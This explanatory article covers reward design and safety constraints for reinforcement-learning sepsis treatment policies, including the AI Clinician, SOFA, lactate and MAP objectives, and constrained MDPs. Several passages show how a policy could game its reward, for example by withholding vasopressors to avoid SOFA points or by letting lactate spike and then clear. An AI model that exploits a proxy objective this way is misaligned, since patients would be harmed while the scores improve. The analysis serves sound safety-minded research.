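# Outcome objectives and safety constraints in AI treatment policies for intensive care

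## The treatment decision and its mathematical form

An AI treatment policy for intensive care is a rule that maps a patient's current condition to a recommended treatment. Researchers compute such rules from the records of past patients. Most of their work concerns how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor to give adults with sepsis over the next few hours. Vasopressors are drugs, such as norepinephrine, that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The designer of a policy must choose an outcome objective, the number that training maximizes, and decide how much risk of harm to allow.

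### Sepsis and its treatment

Sepsis starts with an infection, but much of the danger comes from the body's response to it. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. The international treatment guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Oczkowski, Rochwerg and colleagues, 2026), estimates that there are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year.

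Doctors monitor circulation using mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). MAP is roughly the lower blood-pressure reading plus a third of the gap between the two readings, so a patient at 90/50 has a MAP of about 63. Hypotension is a MAP below a stated limit, often 65. Under the definitions of Singer and colleagues, patients have septic shock if, despite enough fluid, they need a vasopressor to keep MAP at 65 or above and their blood contains more than 2 mmol per litre of lactate, a marker of tissues under strain. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital.

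Jeter, Lehman and colleagues explain in *Learning to Treat Hypotensive Episodes in Sepsis Patients* that blood pressure depends on how much blood the heart pumps, how wide the arteries are and how much fluid the vessels hold. In sepsis, the vessels widen and leak. Intravenous fluid refills them, and a vasopressor narrows them again.

Too much of either treatment is harmful. Fluid that leaks out of the vessels swells the lungs and other organs. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) described how doctors commonly give fluid, often too much, to improve blood pressure and urine output, although this may impair long-term organ function and survival. A vasopressor can narrow vessels so much that the fingers, bowel or kidneys get too little blood, and it can strain the heart or disturb its rhythm.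 Giving too little of either treatment is also dangerous, because organs fail if blood pressure stays low for long. Since either treatment can raise MAP, nobody can judge a dose of one without knowing the dose of the other.

In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) described the traditional sequence as aiming for a MAP above 65, giving fluid until it brought no further improvement (usually at least 30 mL per kilogram, or 2.4 litres for a patient of 80 kg), and only then starting a vasopressor. Under the 2026 guidelines, doctors adjust fluid to the individual patient's response and start vasopressors earlier, according to ICU Management & Practice (2026). CHEST Physician reported a lower MAP goal of 60 to 65 for older patients. This guidance still does not specify the right doses of fluid and vasopressor for a particular patient at a particular hour.

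Intensive-care doctors use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score to track how sick a patient is. They grade each of six organ systems from 0 to 4 and add the grades. The total ranges from 0 to 24, and a higher total means more organ failure.

| Organ system | Main measurement | 0 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen in arterial blood relative to oxygen breathed in (PaO2/FiO2, mm Hg) | 400 or more | Below 100, with breathing support |
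| Blood clotting | Platelets (thousands per µL) | 150 or more | Below 20 |
| Liver | Bilirubin (mg/dL) | Below 1.2 | Above 12.0 |
| Circulation | MAP and drugs that support it | MAP 70 or more, no drugs | High-dose vasopressor |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale (15 is fully alert) | 15 | Below 6 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine (mg/dL) or urine output | Below 1.2 | Above 5.0, or urine below 200 mL a day |

Singer and colleagues used a 2-point rise in the SOFA score after an infection as the practical sign of sepsis, and linked it to hospital mortality above 10%. In *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) kept the six organ systems and the 0 to 24 range but revised several thresholds and updated the list of drugs and machines that count as organ support. Policies that predate the revision use the original version, shown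 in the table.

### The AI Clinician

The founding example of the field is the AI Clinician. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented it as a way to learn dosing from thousands of past treatment decisions. It is no longer the state of the art, but many later systems use its set-up.

The team, based mainly at Imperial College London, used 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis from MIMIC-III. This open-access database contains anonymised intensive-care records collected by a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. For each admission, the team extracted up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis, divided it into four-hour steps, and described each step with 48 variables such as vital signs, laboratory values, age and fluid balance. A clustering algorithm then sorted the steps into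 750 groups in which patients' conditions were similar.

For each treatment, the team defined five dose levels: none, and four bands that each held a quarter of the non-zero doses in the records. The top band was anything over 530 mL in four hours for fluid, and anything over 0.45 µg per kilogram per minute of norepinephrine or its equivalent for vasopressor. This gives 25 possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels, and every recommendation is one of them.

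The objective was survival at 90 days. The reward at the end of each patient's record was +100 if the patient lived and −100 if the patient died, with no intermediate rewards. Critics wanted blood pressure in the objective. Komorowski and colleagues defended the survival objective in 2019 by citing trials in which treatments that improved short-term readings, including blood pressure, urine output and oxygenation, were associated with worse later survival.

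They were less firm about the four-hour step, which they called coarse, a compromise between the data available and the speed at which patients change. The coarseness matters for safety because the system averages repeated vital signs within a step. A patient who spends one hour at a MAP of 50 and three at 75 is recorded at about 69, which hides the hour of low pressure. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, tried steps from one to eight hours for a later sepsis policy. Shorter steps gave higher estimated returns, but at one and two hours so many values were missing that they warned of overtraining.

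In a second American database of 79,073 admissions at 128 hospitals, Komorowski and colleagues found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to those the system recommended. This correlation in old records could arise partly because doctors and the system agree more easily on milder cases. The developers wrote in 2019 that the system was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device. Critics disputed some of its recommendations, and researchers later retrained it with penalties for hazardous doses.

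### One patient in mathematical terms

Komorowski and colleagues modelled treatment as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical form for a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. An invented patient illustrates its parts. She is 70, has pneumonia and sepsis, and is already receiving a low dose of norepinephrine when her record begins. Norepinephrine doses are in µg per kilogram per minute.

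| Step | State at the start | Action over four hours | SOFA total | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | MAP 58, SOFA 9 | 1,000 mL fluid, norepinephrine 0.05 | 9 to 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | MAP 62, SOFA 9 | 250 mL fluid, norepinephrine 0.10 | 9 to 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | MAP 69, SOFA 8 | No fluid, norepinephrine 0.10 | 8 to 6 | 2 | 0 |

The *state*, $s_t$, describes the patient at step $t$. The table shows two numbers, whereas the AI Clinician used 48, and even 48 don't capture everything about a patient. Habli and colleagues give the example of fluid lost in ways that no device records. The software may recommend more fluid when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient is waterlogged.

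The *action*, $a_t$, is the pair of doses. Under the AI Clinician's dose bands, the first action here combines the highest fluid band with the lowest non-zero vasopressor band.

A *transition* is the move from one state to the next. Since the same treatment does not always have the same effect, the model includes a probability for each possible next state, $T(s' \mid s, a)$. The AI Clinician's developers estimated these probabilities by counting. If doctors gave a particular pair of doses 40 times to patients in one state, and in 24 of those cases the patient was in a particular second state four hours later, the estimated probability of that transition is 24/40, or 0.6. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Habli and colleagues warned that, because the system does not take earlier steps into account, it could recommend abrupt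 changes in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice.

The *reward*, $r_t$, is the score for a step. In the table, it is the number of points SOFA falls during the step. Under the AI Clinician's objective, all three entries would be 0, and the +100 or −100 would come at the end.

The *discount factor*, $\gamma$, lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. With the AI Clinician's value of 0.99, the invented patient's three steps add up to $0 + 0.99 \times 1 + 0.99^2 \times 2 \approx 2.95$. The choice of $\gamma$ matters more over a whole stay, which averaged about 14 steps in the AI Clinician's patient records. A reward 14 steps away keeps 87% of its weight at 0.99 but only 23% at 0.9. A low discount factor would therefore favour doses that appear to help within the day.

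A *policy*, $\pi$, assigns an action to every state, or a probability to each action. Its value is the discounted total of rewards that patients would collect on average under it:

$$V_r^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ denotes the average over patients and over chance when doctors follow $\pi$. To find the best policy, the AI Clinician's algorithm started from a random one, calculated the value of every action in every state, changed the policy to choose the highest-valued action in each state, and repeated the last two steps until the policy stopped changing.

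### Learning from records alone

Reinforcement learning methods find a policy from actions and the rewards that follow them. Jeter and colleagues compare medicine with Atari video games, where a program presses buttons, reads the change in score, and can lose as many games as it needs to. Nobody can let a program withhold norepinephrine from a patient in shock to see what happens, and few simulators exist for it to practise on. Researchers therefore use offline reinforcement learning, which computes the policy from recorded decisions and outcomes without trying anything on new patients.

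Records show outcomes only for doses that doctors gave. Suppose that 400 patients in some state received a common pair of doses and 80% survived. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the average is 60. Two other patients in that state received an unusual pair and both survived, so its average is 100. An algorithm that picks the highest average will choose the unusual pair based on only two patients. Estimates for doses that nobody gave are even less reliable, because they are pure extrapolation. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* that methods of this kind tend to overestimate the value of out-of-distribution actions, meaning treatments that the training records hardly contain. They add that avoiding rare doses is not enough, because a series of individually common doses can still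 leave a patient in a condition that the records hardly cover.

Records also reflect doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment. Doctors give the most vasopressor to the sickest patients, so high doses are associated with death in the data even where the drug helped.

The AI Clinician's developers partly guarded against sparse data by leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times and restricting the choice to treatments that doctors used fairly often. Komorowski and colleagues counted 513 of the 750 states in which doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, nearly a third, doctors had taken it 5% of the time or less.

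### Adding a limit on harm

An MDP has a single number to maximise, and a policy that maximises it may take the patient through dangerous states that the number does not reflect. SOFA measures low blood pressure only crudely, since a MAP of 69 mmHg and a MAP of 45 mmHg both score 1 point in a patient receiving no vasoactive drugs. Yan and colleagues note more generally that a SOFA reward encourages movement towards normal physiology but cannot guarantee that each state on the way is safe.

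Their remedy is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds one or more safety costs, numbers that count or weigh harm at each step, and gives each cost a budget. Writing $c_{j,t}$ for the $j$-th safety cost at step $t$ and $d_j$ for its budget, the task is:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_{j,t}\right] \le d_j \quad \text{for every } j$$

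If SOFA improvement is the reward and hypotension is the only cost, the problem is to find the dosing rule under which organ function improves most, among all rules that keep the average patient's total hypotension within the budget. Yan and colleagues mention both quantities as examples, but in their experiment they constrained oxygen saturation (at least 92%) and urine output (at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour) and set no limit on blood pressure.

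In the table above, a step has a cost of 1 if it starts with a MAP below 65 and 0 otherwise. The invented patient's discounted cost is $1 + 0.99 = 1.99$, or roughly eight hours of hypotension. A budget of 1.5, about six hours, would not rule out her treatment, because the budget limits the average cost across patients and others may have no hypotension. No policy could have avoided her first unit of cost, because her MAP was already below 65 when she arrived.

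An alternative is to combine reward and cost into a single score by subtracting the cost, times a weight $\lambda$, from the reward. Suppose policy A improves SOFA by 4 points on average at a cost of 3, and policy B improves it by 3 points at a cost of 1. A scores higher at $\lambda = 0.25$ (3.25 to 2.75), but B scores higher at $\lambda = 1$ (2 to 1). The ranking changes at $\lambda = 0.5$, so the choice depends on whether one unit of cost, four hours of hypotension, matters more than half a SOFA point. Few doctors could answer that, but many could say how many hours of hypotension they would accept. A budget of 1.5 allows B and rules out A without requiring a weight. Separate totals also show how much benefit and harm a policy brings, whereas a combined score of 2 could come from modest benefit with little harm or from large benefit with a lot of harm.

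There is a case for combining outcomes and safety in a single reward. Jeter and colleagues used a weighted sum of SOFA changes, time in hypotension, urine output and a term that favours a MAP above 65, with an automated search choosing the weights that gave the best estimated survival. If survival is what ultimately matters, this is a reasonable way to weight hypotension, and clinicians do not have to set a limit on it. But the weights are only as good as the survival estimate, which comes from the same records as the policy, and they do not fix in advance how much hypotension the policy will produce.

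The CMDP still implies an exchange rate between SOFA improvement and hypotension when its limit on hypotension binds. The rate is the amount of SOFA improvement lost for each unit reduction in hypotension, and common training methods estimate it while learning the policy. Clinicians set the limit and can reconsider it if the calculated rate seems too high.

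## Choosing the outcome to improve

The development team has to choose an objective before anyone can set a limit on harm. Most sepsis policies are designed to improve survival, lower the SOFA score, lower both SOFA and blood lactate, keep MAP within a target range, or achieve some mixture of these. Survival is what patients want, but it is recorded only once per patient, after the last treatment decision. SOFA, lactate and MAP change within hours, so an algorithm can link changes in them to particular doses. But a drug can improve these measures without saving lives.

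### Survival

The AI Clinician's reward was based on survival at 90 days. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on 17,898 MIMIC-III patients and rewarded survival to the end of the intensive-care stay. Hospital records show that endpoint directly, but it counts a patient who dies a week after leaving intensive care as a success. The 90-day endpoint includes that death, but it also includes deaths from cancer or a later infection, which add noise because no dose of norepinephrine in the first three days could have prevented them.

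Either endpoint gives the algorithm little information to learn from. In Raghu and colleagues' data, 2,315 patients died. Patients spent about 58 hours in intensive care on average, or 14 four-hour steps, so the algorithm had to use 2,315 deaths to estimate the effects of roughly 250,000 dosing decisions. A conventional trial would need about 17,000 patients on each of two doses to reliably detect a difference between 87% and 88% survival, and this data set has 17,898 patients for all 25 dose combinations.

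*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a tradeoff in basing the reward on survival or death. This reward is simple and leaves less room for a badly specified goal, but it is so sparse that algorithms need more data to learn from it, and estimates of how well a policy would perform become less certain.

### SOFA and lactate

Raghu and colleagues kept the survival reward, +15 or −15 at the end of the stay, and added a smaller reward at every step:

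$$r_t = -0.025\,\mathbb{1}\left[\text{SOFA}_{t+1}=\text{SOFA}_t>0\right] - 0.125\,(\text{SOFA}_{t+1}-\text{SOFA}_t) - 2\tanh(\text{lactate}_{t+1}-\text{lactate}_t)$$

The first term is a small penalty when SOFA stays at the same non-zero value. The second rewards a fall in SOFA and penalises a rise. The third does the same for lactate, using the function tanh to map any change to a value between −1 and 1. Raghu and colleagues capped lactate's effect at 2 points because it occasionally jumps by far more than usual, and they wanted the step rewards to stay small beside the final reward of ±15.

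The SOFA score of the invented patient in the previous section fell from 9 to 8 in the second step. If her lactate also fell from 3.0 to 2.5 mmol per litre, the first term is 0 because SOFA changed, the second is 0.125, and the third is 2 × tanh(0.5), or 0.924. Her reward for the step is 1.049, and 88% of it comes from the fall in lactate.

The reward generally gives far more weight to lactate than to SOFA. A one-point fall in SOFA earns as much as a lactate fall of 0.06 mmol per litre, which is small enough to be measurement error. A lactate fall of 1 mmol per litre earns as much as a 12-point fall in SOFA. Between the start and the end of a stay, the reward therefore depends mostly on lactate, although people often call it a SOFA reward.

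Because of the cap, a policy could score well by letting lactate spike and then clearing it slowly. If lactate jumps from 2 to 6 in one step, the penalty is 2.0. If it then falls by 1 at each of the next four steps, the policy earns 4 × 1.52, or 6.1. Lactate is back at 2, but the policy has gained about 4.1 points, more than a quarter of the reward for survival. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that step rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they equal the discounted change in some fixed score of the patient's state, because gains and losses then cancel when the patient returns to the same state. As *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out, the formula of Raghu and colleagues does not have this form, so it may change which policy is best.

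Later papers have still used the formula. *medDreamer* (2025) kept its structure, with weights that clinicians set in advance, and added a reward for survival. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) used the 2017 coefficients unchanged to train a language model, and added a penalty of 10 for breaking a sepsis guideline. The formula weights each SOFA point at 0.125, so one violation counts as much as 80 points, although the maximum score is 24.

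*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) changed the weights substantially. It subtracts 0.1 for every SOFA point the patient has at each step, adds 1 for each point of improvement, keeps the weight of 2 for lactate and raises the final reward to ±25. The invented patient's step now scores −0.9 + 1 + 0.924, or 1.024, which is almost the same total as before. But a SOFA point is now worth as much as a lactate fall of 0.55 mmol per litre, about nine times the earlier figure. Both papers' teams chose their weights by trying several settings rather than by asking clinicians how much lactate a SOFA point is worth.

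### How SOFA scores vasopressors

SOFA measures circulatory failure by both low blood pressure and the drugs used to correct it. The table gives the circulation points for several patients under the original score and SOFA-2, the 2025 revision by Ranzani and colleagues. Norepinephrine doses are in µg per kilogram per minute.

| Patient's circulation | Original SOFA | SOFA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 72, no drug | 0 | 0 |
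| MAP 60, no drug | 1 | 1 |
| MAP 45, no drug | 1 | 1 |
| MAP 72 on norepinephrine 0.05 | 3 | 2 |
| MAP 72 on norepinephrine 0.15 | 4 | 2 |
| MAP 72 on norepinephrine 0.30 | 4 | 3 |
| MAP 72 on norepinephrine 0.50 | 4 | 4 |

A patient with an untreated MAP of 60 has a cardiovascular SOFA score of 1. If a doctor starts low-dose norepinephrine and her MAP recovers to 72, the score rises to 3. An objective that rewards falling SOFA counts this as a 2-point deterioration. If the doctor leaves her untreated, the score stays at 1 even if her MAP drifts down to 45.

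The scoring is a sensible way to describe illness. Someone who needs norepinephrine to hold a MAP of 72 is usually sicker than someone whose MAP is 68 without help, and doctors rarely leave a MAP of 45 untreated for long. But when the score becomes a policy's target, the policy can avoid the points for norepinephrine by withholding the drug.

The original SOFA score also stops rising at a low dose of norepinephrine. Going from no norepinephrine to 0.05 adds at least 2 points, while going from 0.15 to 1.0 adds none. Using SOFA as the outcome therefore penalizes a cautious first dose but not an increase to a dangerous one. The score omits vasopressin, which doctors often add to norepinephrine.

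SOFA-2 reduces both problems. It gives 2 points for norepinephrine and epinephrine up to a combined 0.2, 3 points up to 0.4 and 4 points above that. Any other vasopressor scores 2 on its own, and adding one to a low or medium dose of norepinephrine raises the score by a point. Starting norepinephrine at a MAP of 60 now raises the score by 1 point instead of 2, so a team that switches to SOFA-2 halves the conflict but does not remove it.

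How much the conflict matters depends on the rest of the reward. With the coefficients of Raghu and colleagues, starting norepinephrine lowers the reward by 0.25, which a lactate fall of 0.13 mmol per litre offsets. Their policy used vasopressors about as sparingly as doctors did, which gives no sign of a large distortion. With a reward built on SOFA alone, only improvement in other organs can offset the penalty, and that may take a day or more to appear.

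A simple fix is to leave the drug out and score circulation by MAP. The policy can then restore blood pressure without penalty, but the score no longer rewards using less of the drug, so a separate safety cost or dose limit has to account for the harm vasopressors do.

### Change, level and reciprocal

SOFA can be turned into a reward in several ways, which can give very different totals for the same patient. Suppose a patient starts low-dose norepinephrine, stays on it for 24 hours and then comes off it, with no change in any other organ. If the reward is the fall in SOFA at each step, she loses 2 points at the start and regains them six steps later. The net loss is 0.12 with a discount factor of 0.99, and 0.94 with a factor of 0.9. If the record ends while she is still on the drug, she never regains the points. If the reward is instead minus the SOFA score at each step, she loses 2 extra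 points at each of six steps, or nearly 12 in total with a discount factor of 0.99. The vasopressor conflict is therefore minor when the reward is based on the change in SOFA and the discount factor is high, but severe when the reward is based on the score itself.

A reward based only on changes in a severity score barely reflects how long a patient was ill. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the first score minus the last, so a patient who stays at 12 for two days before improving to 6 gets the same total as one who improves from 12 to 6 within hours. A reward based on the score itself at each step gives the two patients different totals.

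Yan and colleagues used a third form, the reciprocal 1/SOFA at each step, because it gives more frequent feedback than mortality and, in their view, fits current practice better. It puts most of the weight on patients who are least ill:

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{4}=0.25 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{10}-\frac{1}{12}\approx 0.017$$

A fall in SOFA score from 4 to 2 raises the formula's value 15 times as much as a fall from 12 to 10. Deterioration from 10 to the maximum of 24 lowers the value by only 0.058, less than a quarter of the gain when a mildly ill patient improves from 4 to 2. The formula is also undefined at a score of 0, so any software that uses it needs to set a minimum score above 0.

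These weights matter more in a CMDP than they would if the policy could choose the best dose for each patient separately. A CMDP limits the average safety cost across patients, so gains for different patients compete. Suppose a treatment lowers SOFA by 2 points for one step and adds one unit of safety cost, and the limit means that each unit must bring at least 0.1 in reward. The policy treats the patient with a SOFA score of 4, where the gain is 0.25, but not the patient with a score of 12, where it is 0.017, so the permitted harm goes to the people who need treatment least.

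The reciprocal of SOFA also favours gambles. A patient who is certain to have a SOFA of 6 scores 0.167, while one with an even chance of 2 or 10 has the same average SOFA but scores 0.30 on average. Few doctors would accept that gamble just because the average SOFA is the same, and most would want to avoid a SOFA of 10. A team that wants frequent feedback can use minus SOFA, which gives both patients the same average score.

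### Smooth versions of SOFA

SOFA is scored in whole points, so it misses many real changes in a patient's condition. *TECM* (2025), which concerns heparin treatment for surgical sepsis, gives the example of platelets. Counts of 102,000 and 149,000 per µL both score 1, while 99,000 scores 2. A patient's count could fall by almost a third without affecting the reward, then trigger a penalty by falling another 3,000 per µL. The paper replaces each of the six stepped component scores with a continuous curve and adds up the results.

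Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, replaced the jump at each threshold $\tau$ with a weighted average of two S-shaped curves, whose widths are $w_1$ and $w_2$:

$$\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-(x-\tau)/w_1}}+\frac{1-\alpha}{1+e^{-(x-\tau)/w_2}}$$

A wider curve follows the original jump less closely and gives the algorithm some credit for movement far from the threshold. The reward is the negative of the smoothed total, minus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the vasopressor dose.

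Smoothing solves the problem of coarse steps, but the changes that came with it matter more. Wang and colleagues left out platelets because too many values were missing, and replaced the usual lung measure with oxygen saturation. They scored circulation by vasopressor dose alone, with thresholds at 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. Before smoothing, a patient on a dose of 0.08 has 2 circulation points and an untreated patient has none, whatever her blood pressure. The separate vasopressor penalty then penalizes the same drug again. Penalizing vasopressors is reasonable when the reward also includes their benefits, but mean arterial pressure appears neither in this reward nor among the six measurements that describe the patient.

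MedGym, the simulated test environment from *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses the same kind of reward, and its simulator makes the bias worse. In its physiological equations, a vasopressor raises lactate, reduces urine output and has no direct benefit. Unless a neural network fitted to each patient's record adds a benefit, the best vasopressor dose in MedGym's sepsis task is zero, and a policy that scores well may simply have learned to withhold the drug.

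The SOFA signal in MedGym's data may also be less frequent than it seems. Laboratories measure values such as bilirubin much less often than monitors record vital signs, so the developers carried the last result forward, and bilirubin hardly changes during many stays. Changes in SOFA from one step to the next tend to come from items that staff update often, such as the vasopressor dose.

### Whether SOFA predicts the effect of treatment on survival

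Patients whose SOFA score rises die more often, but SOFA is a suitable reward only if treatments that lower it also lower mortality. *SOFA and mortality endpoints in randomized controlled trials* (de Grooth, Geenen and colleagues, 2017) compared treatments' effects on SOFA with their effects on mortality across 87 trials. In trials that reported the change in SOFA from baseline, the effect on SOFA explained 32% of the variation in the effect on mortality. In trials that reported SOFA on a fixed day, it explained 12%, and the relation was not statistically significant.

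This supports rewarding change in SOFA rather than its level on a chosen day. But change in SOFA did not explain two thirds of the variation in mortality effects. The trials also measured change over days, and a change over four hours, much of it perhaps from adjusting a vasopressor, may not carry the same information.

Early deaths can distort a comparison of SOFA scores. In CITRIS-ALI, a trial of vitamin C in 167 patients with sepsis and severe lung injury, Fowler and colleagues (2019) found that SOFA fell by about 3 points in both groups over 96 hours, with no significant difference. Yet 30% of patients on vitamin C died within 28 days, compared with 46% on placebo. Patients who died before 96 hours had no score at that point, which can make the group with more early deaths look healthier than it was. The difference in deaths may also have been due to chance. *Intravenous Vitamin C in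 Adults with Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit* (Lamontagne and colleagues, 2022) reported that among 872 patients, death or persistent organ dysfunction was more common with vitamin C (44.5%) than without it (38.5%).

An algorithm can make the same mistake about early deaths. If the reward is minus SOFA at each step, a patient who lives ten more steps at a SOFA of 15 adds −150 to her total, while one who dies now adds nothing. Dying early therefore scores better unless death carries a large penalty. The 2022 reward with ±25 at the end avoids this problem because 14 steps at a SOFA of 15 subtract 21, which is less than the 50-point gap between survival and death. MedGym removes the incentive by running every simulated sepsis patient for a fixed 96 hours, but it doesn't include death as a state variable either.

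*Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023) uses changes in SOFA and lactate over one and two steps, together with survival, to discard doses that look poor. It then trains the final policy on survival alone, choosing among the doses that remain. Because SOFA adds points for vasopressor use, the method could still discard a good dose, but the final policy is not rewarded for lowering the score at the expense of survival.

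Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, compared several sets of indicators. They used MIMIC-III records of 14,012 patients, of whom 14.5% died, and had an algorithm infer the weight of each indicator from doctors' decisions. Besides SOFA, MAP and lactate, they tested two measurements that a decision tree had picked out as most closely related to death: oxygen in arterial blood and prothrombin time, a measure of how quickly blood clots.

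| Indicators in the reward | Estimated mortality under the policy |
|---|---|
| SOFA and quick SOFA (a short bedside version) | 14.5% |
| MAP and lactate | 17.2% |
| Arterial oxygen and prothrombin time | 14.7% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, MAP and lactate | 14.1% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, arterial oxygen and prothrombin time | 13.9% |
| MAP, lactate, arterial oxygen and prothrombin time | 11.3% |
| All of these | 12.2% |

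Yu and Huang's estimates carry a margin of about half a percentage point, so several rows are indistinguishable from the clinicians' 14.5%. MAP and lactate do worst alone and best in combination with the two measurements from the decision tree, and adding SOFA to the best set makes it slightly worse. These results are not a reliable ranking of the indicators, because they are estimates from old records in a single database, and the two added measurements were promising candidates because they tracked death in that same database. The table does establish that the choice of reward can change estimated mortality by 6 percentage points.

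### Blood pressure as the objective

MAP responds to treatment within minutes, and monitors record it continuously. It is also the easiest of these outcomes to improve without helping the patient. López and colleagues (2004) gave patients in septic shock 546C88, a drug that raises blood pressure by blocking nitric oxide production. A policy trained only to raise MAP would have recommended this drug, but 59% of the patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 49% on placebo.

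MedGym's second task, treating acute hypotension, has a more careful MAP objective. The reward is 1 while MAP is between 65 and 80. Below 65 it is

$$\max\left(-2,\ 1-\left(\frac{\text{MAP}-65}{12.5}\right)^2\right)$$

with a matching curve above 80. There is also a penalty of 0.8 times the square of the vasopressor dose, as a fraction of the maximum, and one of 0.5 for each mmol per litre of lactate above 2. A MAP of 60 scores 0.84 and a MAP of 50 scores −0.44. Raising MAP from 60 to 65 therefore gains 0.16, which justifies up to 45% of the maximum dose if lactate does not change. Raising it from 50 gains 1.44, more than the penalty for the full dose. This reward pays for treating hypotension, pays more when it is severe, and gives no credit for pushing MAP from 65 to 80. It contains nothing about survival.

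Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri (2023), in *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of adding mean arterial pressure (MAP) to a survival reward. They built two policies from 20,496 intensive-care stays with the AI Clinician's set-up. The first policy received only +100 if the patient was alive at 90 days and −100 if not. The second also lost a point for each mm Hg of MAP below 65 at every four-hour step. A step at a MAP of 60 therefore loses 5 points, or 2.5% of the 200-point difference between survival and death. Under this reward, avoiding one such step offsets a drop of up to 2.5 percentage points in the chance of survival.

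For patients with low MAP, the survival-only policy recommended no fluid 5.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the policy with the MAP term. The share of recommendations with vasopressor doses above 0.20 rose from 21% to 37%. Doctors had given these patients no vasopressor 67% of the time.

Drudi and colleagues also reported a better result for the policy with the MAP term. The lower end of its estimated value was 88.64, against 86.01 for survival alone. Ignoring discounting, those figures correspond to survival of about 94% and 93%. MAP penalties can only reduce a score, so the comparison is not biased in favor of the policy with the MAP term. Drudi and colleagues concluded that frequent feedback had helped the algorithm learn and that aggressive vasopressor doses may be desirable.

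The explanation is doubtful. Both policies came from the same model of how patients respond, and the algorithm computes the best policy for that model exactly, however late the reward arrives. Within the model, no policy can produce better survival than the one trained on survival alone. If the policy trained with the MAP term did better on held-out patients, either the model was wrong about those patients in a way that the term happened to correct, or the difference was due to chance. The change in doses strongly suggests that the objective matters, but the 2.6-point difference is only weak evidence that the new doses are better.

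### Testing an objective before training

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, showed that a policy's good result can depend on how the rewards are weighted. They studied ventilator settings for Covid-19 patients and combined early rewards for gas exchange with final rewards for survival, length of stay and discharge destination. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well in a first evaluation, but 44% of those did poorly when the team changed the balance between early and final rewards and evaluated them again. This check assumes that each part of the reward is clinically desirable by itself, which is not true of the circulation points in SOFA.

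A team can find such failures before training anything by ranking recorded patients with the proposed reward and asking clinicians whether the order is right. The table gives an example with four invented patients over one four-hour step. The 1/SOFA column uses the score at the end of the step, and the last column shows the MAP penalty of Drudi and colleagues at the same point.

| What happened | Fall in SOFA | Raghu and colleagues | 1/SOFA | MAP penalty |
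|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine started at 0.05; MAP 60 to 72, SOFA 6 to 8, lactate steady | −2 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| No treatment; MAP 60 to 58, SOFA steady at 6, lactate steady | 0 | −0.025 | 0.167 | −7 |
| Severely ill; SOFA 12 to 10, lactate 4.0 to 3.5, MAP 70 | 2 | 1.17 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Mildly ill; SOFA 4 to 2, lactate steady, MAP 75 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0 |

Most intensive-care doctors would rank the untreated patient with a falling MAP last. Only the MAP penalty does so, but it does not distinguish among the other three patients. All three rewards that use SOFA rank the untreated patient above the one whose blood pressure was restored by norepinephrine. The reciprocal reward also ranks her above the severely ill patient who is recovering.

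To test a reward properly, the team would draw pairs of steps from the records, show clinicians the measurements and treatments without the reward, and ask which patient had the better four hours. Pairs on which two candidate rewards disagree are the most useful. The clinicians should judge some pairs independently of each other, because a reward cannot be expected to agree with them more often than they agree among themselves. With 100 pairs, a reward that ranked patients at random would usually agree with a clinician on 40 to 60, so agreement on 58 would not show that a reward is better than chance. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses preferences in clinical notes to learn the objective itself.

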